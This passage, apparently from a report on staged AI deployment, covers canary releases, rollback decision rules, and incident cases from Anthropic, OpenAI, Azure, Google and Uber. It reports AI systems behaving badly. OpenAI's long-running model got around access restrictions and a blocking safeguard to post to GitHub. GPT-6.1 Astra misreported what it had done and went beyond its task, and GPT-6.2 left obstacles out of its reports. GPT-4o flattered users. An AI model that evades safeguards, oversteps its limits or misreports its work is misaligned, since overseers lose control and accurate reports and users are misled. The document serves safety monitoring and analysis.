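Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from ordinary variation. When more people complained after 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect the increase with the load-balancing change. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the decline users reported seemed random. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

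Recording the server type would probably have exposed the misrouting more easily than any measure of answer quality. Almost no short requests should reach servers meant for long ones, so even 0.8% would stand out. The corrupted output was also easy to recognize because it contained unexpected characters, and Anthropic has added tests for these. The compiler bug had no such sign, and finding it by slicing would have required recording the chip, the model and the batch size together.

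### From a few requests to many users

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the misrouting had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests misrouted could have been much lower, because each person sends many. If failures are independent, the share of users affected is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, by the earlier rule for seeing a failure at least once, where n is now the number of requests each person sends.

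| Requests per user | Users affected if 0.8% of requests fail | Users affected if 16% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 29% |
| 10 | 8% | 83% |
| 45 | 30% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 55% | Almost 100% |

At the initial rate, 45 requests each would be enough for 30% of users to encounter the fault, and a coding agent can send that many in one task. The real calculation is more complicated because the rate changed over time and the failures weren't independent. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

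For a given share of bad requests, sticky routing affects fewer people but harms each of them more. In the extreme case, where every user stays on one server, if 0.8% of requests are bad, then 0.8% of users get only bad answers. Those users would find Claude obviously broken while most others would see nothing wrong, which helps explain the contradictory reports Anthropic received.

A developer should calculate the share of requests that fail, the share of users who encounter a failure, and the number of failures per affected user. The share of requests that fail can be small even when a large share of users encounter a failure. The number of failures per affected user shows whether a few people are encountering many failures.

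### People in crisis

Failures can also cluster among people in a particular state of mind, which device records do not show. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of distress or dependence.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
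| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two columns aren't exactly comparable for suicide, since the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The figures also estimate how many people may be vulnerable and don't measure how often ChatGPT fails them. But if a model gave bad answers to 5% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania, those failures would affect only five in every million messages, and an average over all traffic would hide them.

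A small share of users can still be many people. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000, while 0.15% is 1.2 million. A canary of 20,000 users would include only about 14 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Adding more of these people to the canary to fill a quota would make the estimate more precise, but it would expose those most at risk to an unproven version. A safer first step is a deployment simulation that includes more of their past conversations.

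Anthropic's study of disempowerment also found large differences between conversation topics. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or society, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300.

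Searching for slices with poor ratings would not have found these conversations. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average. Approval was above average even when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. It fell well below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, and these users often expressed regret.

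The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A change in topics can't fully explain this, because the share rose within the high-risk topics too. But the people who gave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, but Sharma and colleagues had no control group, so they couldn't tell whether the models caused it.

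### Measurement error at very low rates

OpenAI accepts some false alarms to detect more of the conversations that show signs of crisis. These errors inflate the share of users flagged more than the share of messages flagged. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. This adds 0.001 percentage points to the share of messages, a tenth of OpenAI's 0.01% figure for psychosis and mania. But if each person sends 50 messages a week and one flag is enough to count them, the detector wrongly flags about 0.05% of users, which is most of the reported 0.07%. OpenAI doesn't give its detector's error rates in the announcement, and warns that the estimates may change materially.

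Judging the model's replies adds another uncertainty. When clinicians rated whether replies in these conversations were desirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. A developer can't measure a failure rate of 1% or 2% precisely if experts disagree on about a quarter of the cases.

Published margins of error often leave all this out. Sharma and colleagues estimate that users adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.045–0.052%. That interval covers only sampling error. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 30,000, it would raise the estimate by about half the interval's width. Other errors lower the estimate. The initial screening missed just over 10% of relevant conversations, and many users who act on bad advice never return to say so. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's,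 but a one-level error can turn a moderate rating into a severe one. The researchers say that their figures aren't precise estimates.

Model graders may also exaggerate severity. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) reports a small trial in which a pair of model graders and an expert rated the same 100 replies. At one threshold for a severe error, the graders flagged every reply the expert had marked as severe, but they flagged about five times as many replies in total. The published rates imply that the expert marked only two replies as severe, so even the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the graders catch severe errors reliably.

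In *ERRORQUAKE*, the rate at which the judges were too severe ranged from 15% to 55% between models, though the paper argues that its model rankings are still sound because the exaggeration isn't specific to particular models. If a grader is harsher on the new version's style than on the old one's, the canary will seem to have more severe failures even when people would see no difference. Before comparing rare failures between two versions, a developer should have people check a sample of flagged replies from each, without telling them which version wrote which reply.

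## Deciding whether to expand, stop or roll back

When a stage ends, somebody has to decide whether to release the new version to more people. Often a launch date is approaching and the team wants to move on, which makes it easy to explain away a bad figure. The developer should therefore write the decision rule before the stage begins, when nobody knows which figures will be inconvenient.

### Writing the rule in advance

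A decision rule states which measures can block expansion, how large a change in each one counts, and what happens if a measure fails. The company behind the hypothetical coding assistant might write this rule for its canary.

| Measure | Expand if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes or sends something without permission | Nobody has confirmed a case | Roll back after one confirmed case |
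| Crashes | The data rule out a rise of more than 5% | Pause and find the cause |
| Complaints from all users | The data rule out a rise of more than 20% | Enlarge the control group or extend the stage; roll back if the rise is clear |
| Complaints from users who resume an idle session | There is no significant rise | Roll back |
| Expert testers' written concerns | Someone has answered each one with evidence | Wait |
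| Approval ratings | There is no clear fall | Pause |

The company has to rule out a rise in complaints across all users above a set limit, because in a canary this small, blocking only statistically significant rises would stop very little. The limit has to suit the size of the stage. With a margin of error of about 14%, a harmless version would pass only about 30% of the time if the limit were 10%. With a limit of 20%, it would pass about 81% of the time, but a version with the idle-session fault would also pass more than half the time. The company therefore needs a separate limit for complaints from people who resume idle sessions.

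Measures often conflict. A new version can please its users while giving more dangerous answers, and if the company combines all the measures into one score, a large enough rise in approval will offset the increase in dangerous answers. Under this rule, higher approval can't make up for a failure on another measure. The rule also includes testers' concerns because a person may notice a problem that nobody thought to measure.

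The rule should also say who may override it. At Azure, Microsoft's monitoring software once blocked an update to the service that allocates computing resources. The team was sure from experience that the errors had another cause, and the release manager had the block lifted. When the software blocked the update again at the next stage, the team investigated properly and found that the update had caused the errors. By the time customers reported problems, engineers had sent out a fix. Teams at Google have also ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. It seems safest to let any engineer on duty pause a release, but to require a named person outside the team to approve an override and write down the reason.

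### How Google, Azure and Uber halt a release

Google checks hundreds of thousands of changes a day with a central system, the Canary Analysis Service. It compares a canary with a control group over the same period, using measures such as crashes and failed requests, and needs at least five minutes of data. If any check fails, the whole canary fails, and the release software can stop the rollout, reverse the change or alert an engineer. Google has the service report a pass or fail without a p-value, so that individual teams don't invent their own thresholds.

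The service also learns which checks fail routinely for a given program and ignores them. This reduces false alarms, but if a team keeps retrying a bad release, the service can start ignoring the failures that release causes. Google estimates that the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and teams that don't use it have noticeably more incidents. However, Google hasn't measured the service's accuracy directly, and the teams that adopted it may have been more careful to begin with.

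At Azure, it is harder to tell which release caused a fault. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes more than 300 releases a day, with about 45% of server clusters receiving more than one on the same day, so any recent update could be responsible for a server crash. Microsoft's Gandalf software first groups error messages by type and forecasts how often each type should occur, based on the past 30 days. It then flags counts more than four standard deviations from the forecast.

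Each fault then counts as a vote against every update installed on that server shortly before it, and as a veto for every update installed shortly after it, since an update can't cause an earlier fault. With P votes and B vetoes, an update's score is

score = log[(P − B + 1) ÷ (B + 1)]

Suppose 50 faults follow an update. If 4 similar faults came before it, the score is log(47 ÷ 5), or about 2.2. If 45 came before it, the score is log(6 ÷ 46), or about −2.0, and the update probably didn't cause the faults. Gandalf combines the scores for several periods and gives the most weight to the first hour after the update. It also ignores an update that accounts for fewer than 80% of the servers with the fault. A classifier trained on past releases then uses the number of servers and customers affected to determine whether to stop the update.

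A quick analysis uses data from the hour before and after each update and gives a result in about five minutes. A slower one uses 30 days of data and takes about three hours. According to Microsoft, the slower analysis covers faults that take days to appear. In one case, servers began crashing a day after a network update because its installation script did not account for one version of the hardware.

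Li and colleagues report that in 2018 Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' software, and that 92.4% of its alarms were correct. They report 100% recall (the share of real faults it caught), but they count only serious outages as misses. The same year, Gandalf raised 39 alarms in more than 1,200 regional releases of the services that manage those machines. Two of the alarms were false, and it missed two real faults.

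The paper gives recall for this second group as 99.8%, but 37 faults caught out of 39 is 94.9%. The higher figure seems to be the share of approved releases that were sound, which will always be high when few releases are faulty. Gandalf missed one fault because a log was incomplete and the other because the faulty program reported only a generic time-out. It also depends on engineers to tell it which errors matter. In a test on releases from early 2019, removing the weights they had set for new kinds of error cut recall by 73%.

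Uber can attribute a fault more directly, because it compares people who have a new app feature with people who don't. Its engineers set a separate threshold for each measure, since some are noisier than others. A sequential test checks for a difference above the threshold as data comes in, and the software withdraws the feature if the test finds one. If the test reaches the planned number of users without finding such a difference, the rollout counts as safe. For one typical measure, ruling out a 3% change with 90% confidence takes about 18,000 users across both groups. Uber says the system has handled thousands of rollouts unattended and doubled their speed, but doesn't publish how often it raises false alarms or misses faults.

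All three systems mainly monitor crashes, errors and similar events, so an AI developer also has to monitor a grader's flags to catch bad answers. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. Monitoring settings can also help. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally shortened the "Extended" thinking time of GPT-5.2 and didn't restore the setting until 4 February. An automatic comparison of the old and new settings could have revealed the mistake on the first day.

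### False alarms and missed faults

A developer can't minimise false alarms and missed faults at the same time. If p is the probability that a new version is faulty, stopping is the better choice when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed fault)

If expanding a faulty version would do 20 times as much harm as delaying a sound one, the developer should stop when the chance of a fault is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it should stop only when the chance is above 50%. These estimates of harm are rough guesses, but a team that writes them down has to state how much a delay matters.

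The right balance between false alarms and missed faults also depends on how many alarms engineers can investigate. Li and colleagues found that small teams wanted few false alarms, while teams running critical services wanted to catch every fault. In early 2018, Azure had to update millions of servers quickly to fix Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in processors. It set Gandalf to catch as many faults as possible because it had enough engineers to check every alarm. With the same setting, a smaller group of engineers could have started ignoring alarms.

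A developer can stop expanding a release without rolling it back. Pausing causes little disruption and exposes no new users, so a developer can pause on weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence before rolling back. A pause is a poor response if the fault can do serious damage, because everyone already in the stage keeps the faulty version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, more flattering to users. The case shows what can happen without a clear rule for conflicting evidence. The update combined several changes that had each looked good in separate tests. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

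*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how the company chose the update. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, users preferred one called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise people.

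| Check before release | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | Not broad or deep enough to catch flattery |
| Safety evaluations | HH was among the best candidates | The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users |
| A/B test | Users liked HH and returned more often | Flattery could improve both measures |
| Expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | Their doubts couldn't block the launch |
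| Test for flattery | None in the release process | |

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI had a warning from its experts and chose to give more weight to the good results from its users.

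OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. In its release notes, it promised "subtle changes" that would guide conversations towards productive outcomes. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.

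OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours over it to avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

The version OpenAI restored, an update from late March, also had a sycophancy problem, although OpenAI described it as more balanced. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A developer should therefore check that the version it plans to restore would pass the same decision rule.

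### Why a longer canary would probably have passed it

Testing with more users makes a measurement more precise, but it doesn't help if the measure counts the fault as an improvement. Suppose 55% of people prefer a flattering reply to an honest one. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is about 0.3. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in releasing the update.

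Another week or two of testing would probably have looked good as well, because people were returning to HH more often. For some users, returning every day could even be part of the harm. A longer test might still have helped if people grew tired of the praise. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

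A canary that used different measures could have caught the fault. OpenAI could have used a grader for flattery and read a sample of the written complaints from the people testing HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its competitor Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. A simpler remedy would have been to let the expert testers delay the release until someone had investigated their doubts.

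After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and promised to improve its A/B tests and make its announcements more informative, including about known limitations.

It is unclear whether OpenAI ever used the opt-in "alpha" stage that it announced for some updates after the rollback. Its release notes up to August 2026 don't mention one. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* reports that a list of "Alpha" models briefly appeared in ChatGPT, but apparently by accident. An alpha stage might have missed the flattery, since people who volunteer to try a chatbot may be especially likely to enjoy its praise.

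### How many failures happen before recovery

A developer can estimate before a release how much harm a fault could do before everyone is back on the old version:

failures = all users × share with the new version × uses per user per day × failure rate × days to detect and reverse

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that each received two replies a day and that one reply in 1,000 was harmful. The update was in use for roughly four full days, counting the gradual rollout and rollback as half a day each. A release to all users would produce 4 million harmful replies (500 million × 2 × 0.001 × 4), while a release to 1% of users over the same period would produce 40,000.

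This comparison overstates the advantage of the small release, because a developer usually takes longer to notice a fault when fewer people encounter it. Suppose instead that the developer notices the fault after 50,000 harmful replies, whatever the size of the release, and then needs one more day to roll the release back.

| | 1% release | 100% release |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies per day | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
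| Time until the developer notices | 5 days | About 1 hour |
| Harmful replies before it notices | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmful replies during the day of reversal | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 60,000 | 1,050,000 |

The small release still prevents about 94% of the harm, but all of that reduction comes after the developer has noticed the fault. To reduce the 50,000 harmful replies that come before then, the developer needs a more sensitive measure, such as a comparison with a control group or a grader for that particular failure. A faster rollback matters most for a full release, where rolling back an hour sooner prevents about 42,000 harmful replies.

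### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback only changes which version people use next. It doesn't restore the files an agent deleted or unsend its emails, and it can't help someone who has already quit a job on a flattering model's advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases span months and several versions, so nobody can attribute them to the April update alone, but returning to an older model couldn't have undone the harm.

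The faulty version's output can also affect the restored one. If a user continues an old conversation, the restored model receives the earlier flattery as part of its input, and a memory feature may carry some of it into new conversations. If its records show which version wrote what, the developer can clear the affected memories and offer users a new conversation. It should also exclude ratings of the faulty version from later training, which might otherwise reward the same behaviour again.

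Sometimes the old version is more dangerous than the new one. Rolling back Azure's fix for Meltdown and Spectre, for example, would have made its servers vulnerable again. The old version may also be unable to read data that the new one has saved. In such cases the developer needs to repair the new version or switch off the faulty part. Changing the system prompt is quicker than replacing a model, but according to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin argued during the GPT-4o episode that instructions can't simply switch off flattery a model learned in training.

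Before the first stage, the developer should test the rollback and have enough servers ready to run the old version for everyone. A plan that works for a 1% canary may fail when all users have to move back at once.

### Legal duties after release

Some developers are also legally required to report serious incidents. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2025 to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Their developers must track and document these incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.

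Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and their start date depends on the type of system. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must tell the authorities before it conducts any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A developer that rolls back quickly should therefore keep an exact copy of the faulty version and its records.

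California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It includes, for example, a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, but probably not an update that only made a model flatter its users.

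## What limited release has caught and what it has missed

A case supports staged deployment only if it shows that pre-release evaluation missed a fault that a limited stage then revealed. Companies seldom publish enough to establish both points. OpenAI came close in July 2026, when it described how it had withdrawn its staff's access to an unreleased model.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In its post of 20 July about long-running models, OpenAI reports that limited, monitored use of a new model inside the company revealed unwanted actions that its existing evaluations had missed. The model was designed to work by itself for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it.

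On one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the task's public rules called for a submission on GitHub. The model worked around the restrictions on outside access and posted its results to GitHub. On another task, it kept trying to obtain other systems' private solutions after a safeguard blocked its first attempt. Many safety controls check one action at a time, so a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would have approved.

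OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, gave users more ways to inspect long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had not seen the model get around the safeguards in any serious way.

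This is good evidence that limited use can reveal what evaluations miss, but it comes entirely from OpenAI, which doesn't say how many users, runs or incidents there were. The replay probably makes the safeguards look more effective than they are, because OpenAI built them in response to the same incidents. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out.

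The GitHub submission also happened during an internal evaluation of how well the model could train a small language model. The model needed an hour to get round the restrictions, so a ten-minute test would have missed the behaviour. Long runs and a route to the outside world may have mattered more than whether OpenAI called it a test or a deployment.

### Turning incidents into evaluations

OpenAI calls the tests it built from these failures incident-derived evaluations. To build one, a developer can take the record of a run that went wrong and restore the instructions, files and tools as they were before the unwanted action. The candidate model then continues from that point. Models can act differently from the same starting point, so the developer repeats the run and counts how often the unwanted action happens again.

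Testers need to run the old model on the same test. If it misbehaves in 12 of 40 repeats and the new model does so in 2 of 40, the new model has probably improved on this task. If the old model behaves well in all 40, the failure may have been rare, or the reconstruction may have left out whatever triggered it. A perfect score for the new model would then be very little evidence that the failure has been fixed.

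OpenAI found that improvements on its evaluations built from incidents led to safer behaviour in real use, though it published no figures. Even a good set of incidents covers only failures that somebody noticed. A developer who trains a model on these incidents should hold some out, because a model that improves only on the incidents it trained on may have learned those situations without changing its general behaviour.

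### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's coding assistant got worse in March and April 2026 because of three separate changes, which affected different users at different times.

| Change | Dates | Where it applied | Anthropic's checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for users who kept the default | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits |
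| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Resumed sessions with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | No fault found |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | No fault found |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown the loss of quality, but it misjudged whether users would prefer faster answers or better ones. Most people kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, so a developer who looked only at settings might have thought users were satisfied.

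The idle-session bug was much harder to find, and Anthropic took over a week to identify and confirm its cause. Many employees used a different build from customers, and an unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public build missed it.

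Telemetry might have revealed the bug without anyone having to judge the model's answers. To save money, Anthropic caches text the model has already processed so that it doesn't have to process it again. The bug kept changing the stored conversation, so later requests couldn't use the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of failed cache lookups after each idle break would probably have shown the problem.

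In the third change, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to see the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the word limits.

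A better pre-release evaluation could have prevented this fault, which might have been hard to detect with a canary. If the 3% drop means that success fell from 80% to 77%, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 2,900 graded tasks in each group. An evaluation can use fewer because it can run the same tasks with and without the word limits, which removes much of the variation between tasks.

Anthropic says users made it possible to find and fix the problems by using the program's feedback command and posting examples online. Software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the many complaints had "real problems" behind them, but stresses that the models themselves weren't to blame. Complaints probably came mainly from people watching the assistant work, however. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) quotes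 a user who warned that in automated work, a drop in quality can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

Internal use by Anthropic's staff was a form of limited release, and it missed the idle-session bug. Anthropic doesn't mention a canary release for any of the three changes in its account, so we can't tell from this episode how well one would have worked.

### What 6,852 session files can show

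One heavy user tried to measure the decline before Anthropic explained it. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) is an analysis, written by Claude, of 6,852 session files from that user's work between 30 January and 1 April. InfoQ credits an analysis with the same totals to Stella Laurenzo.

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to a file the model hadn't recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
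|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The assistant's behaviour in these sessions clearly changed, but the three faults can't explain most of it. Files read per edit had fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic's first change. The data end before the word limits came in and cover less than a week of the idle-session bug.

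The user's work also changed. In February the user ran one to three sessions at once, and in early March they ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341 a month. The table's percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the first period and about 15,000 in the last, so a few unusual tasks could have affected the baseline.

The analysis also reports that a script for detecting phrases such as "good stopping point" went off 173 times after 8 March and never before that date. This figure is less useful than it looks, because the user seems to have written the script only after the trouble began, adding phrases as the model used them.

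The analysis also estimates that the model's reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that hiding the reasoning was only a display setting, and that Claude might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. His reply doesn't fully answer the claim, because the estimate also used a signature attached to each block of reasoning, and the drop came before the reasoning was hidden from this user. Cherny also pointed to a February change that let Opus 4.6 decide how long to think, which could explain a real drop.

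These records would be much more useful with a control group. If Anthropic compared files read per edit between randomly chosen users of the old and new versions, a change in one person's workload wouldn't matter. The analysis includes a proposal to use signals from heavy users to catch a decline early.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Pre-release tests are sometimes enough to find a failure. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task without asking.

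According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had also become less likely to give up when a task became hard. OpenAI decided that this improvement didn't make up for the model's failures.

The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The original report didn't name the evaluations, so outsiders can't tell whether they were based on earlier incidents. Since OpenAI never released the model, outsiders also can't check how often it would have misbehaved in ordinary use.

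OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Holding back one version evidently didn't fix every problem with how these models report their work.

### The cases side by side

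| Case | Pre-release evaluation | Limited stage | What revealed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto kidney model | Missed it | Silent trial revealed it | Comparison with later surgery |
| Tesla Beta 10.3 | Missed it | Early-access release revealed it | Drivers' reports |
| Bing chat | Missed it | Limited preview revealed it | Long conversations with users |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Had no test for it | A/B test favoured the faulty version | Complaints after full release |
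| Anthropic's serving faults of 2025 | Missed them | Canaries missed them | Users' complaints, then an investigation |
| GPT-5.1's calculator hacking | Missed it | No result published | Real use, and later a replay |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Missed it | Internal use revealed it | Monitored runs |
| Claude Code's reasoning effort | Showed the loss of quality | No result published | Users' complaints |
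| Claude Code's idle-session bug | Missed it | Staff use missed it | Users' complaints, then an investigation |
| Claude Code's word limits | Missed it | Internal testing missed it | A broader evaluation after release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Revealed it | Not released | Internal tests |

Limited stages did best when the failure was conspicuous, such as sudden braking or an agent posting publicly, or when there was a clear outcome to check against, as with the kidney model. The stages that failed mostly had to detect worse or more flattering answers, which can look normal individually.

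### The study behind the 53% figure

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classes 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) as "silent", meaning that no monitoring alert went off and people discovered the problem only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. She concludes that both monitoring and evaluation failed to detect these incidents.

Bajaj took the incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company reports and the press. She also wrote 14 composite incidents based on anonymised company failures, but left them out of the 53%. In one of the public incidents, a lawyer submitted fictitious court cases generated by ChatGPT. Another involved the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999 and led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Neither has much in common with a canary release of a language model.

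Bajaj labelled all 36 incidents herself. An engineer at Meta checked 20 of them and agreed every time on the type of failure, but nobody checked her labels for which incidents were silent. Those labels are hard to reconcile with her figures for speed of detection. She labelled 19 incidents silent, which by her definition means they took weeks or months to discover, but half of the 36 came to light within about 72 hours, so at most 18 could have taken that long.

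Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of evaluation itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without those five, 14 of the remaining 31 incidents (45%) were silent. Both shares are uncertain because there are so few cases. If the 36 incidents were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the original 19 of 36 would run from about 37% to 68%.

The faults in the study aren't a random sample, and the bias could go either way. A fault that an alarm catches within an hour rarely reaches a court, so the study probably includes too few detected faults. But it also can't include faults that nobody discovered, which would all count as silent.

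The study doesn't record whether the developer used a limited release. Its taxonomy includes failures caused by missing canary tests, within a wider category of operational failures, but every incident in that category is one of the composites. The 53% figure is a reason to doubt ordinary alarms, but not evidence of how often staged deployment works.

### Why published cases give no catch rate

A limited release's catch rate is the number of faults it catches divided by the number that reach it. Published cases aren't enough to calculate this rate, because companies and journalists don't report caught and missed faults equally often. Two companies could therefore have the same public record but different catch rates.

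| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the stage catches | 80 | 10 |
| Faults that get past it | 20 | 50 |
| True catch rate | 80% | 17% |
| Caught faults that become public | 2 | 2 |
| Missed faults that become public | 10 | 10 |
| Catch rate in the public record | 17% | 17% |

Company A's record looks bad because it fixes most faults quietly and only the ones it misses reach the press. A company that publicises its successes could look better than it is. Collecting more public cases wouldn't correct these biases unless someone also knew what share of caught faults and what share of missed faults become public.

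A developer can learn more from its own records by logging every fault it finds at each stage and after full release. The records would still omit faults that nobody notices. To estimate how many there are, the developer can add harmless faults to some canaries without telling the engineers who monitor them. If the engineers find 18 of 20, the estimated catch rate is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 99%. This estimate applies only to faults that resemble the planted ones.

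### Fixing faults without fixing the cause

OpenAI defends what it calls iterative deployment, releasing a system in steps and learning from each one. It argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never perfectly match real use. The idle-session bug supports that argument, since few testers would think to leave a coding session alone for an hour and then check every later turn.

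Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, praises OpenAI for pausing its long-running model and publishing what went wrong. He accepts that releasing slightly more capable models one at a time can give early warnings. But he thinks OpenAI mostly fixed the visible failures and left their cause in place, which is that the model puts finishing its task above following its instructions. In his view, a developer that keeps doing this is "sitting on a time bomb", because a more capable model will find ways around the fixes.

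OpenAI tried to change the model as well as the safeguards around it, by training it to remember instructions on long runs. But its replay measured how many unwanted actions the safeguards caught, which can rise even if the model attempts just as many. Mowshowitz also worries that repeatedly correcting visible failures could teach a model to hide them.

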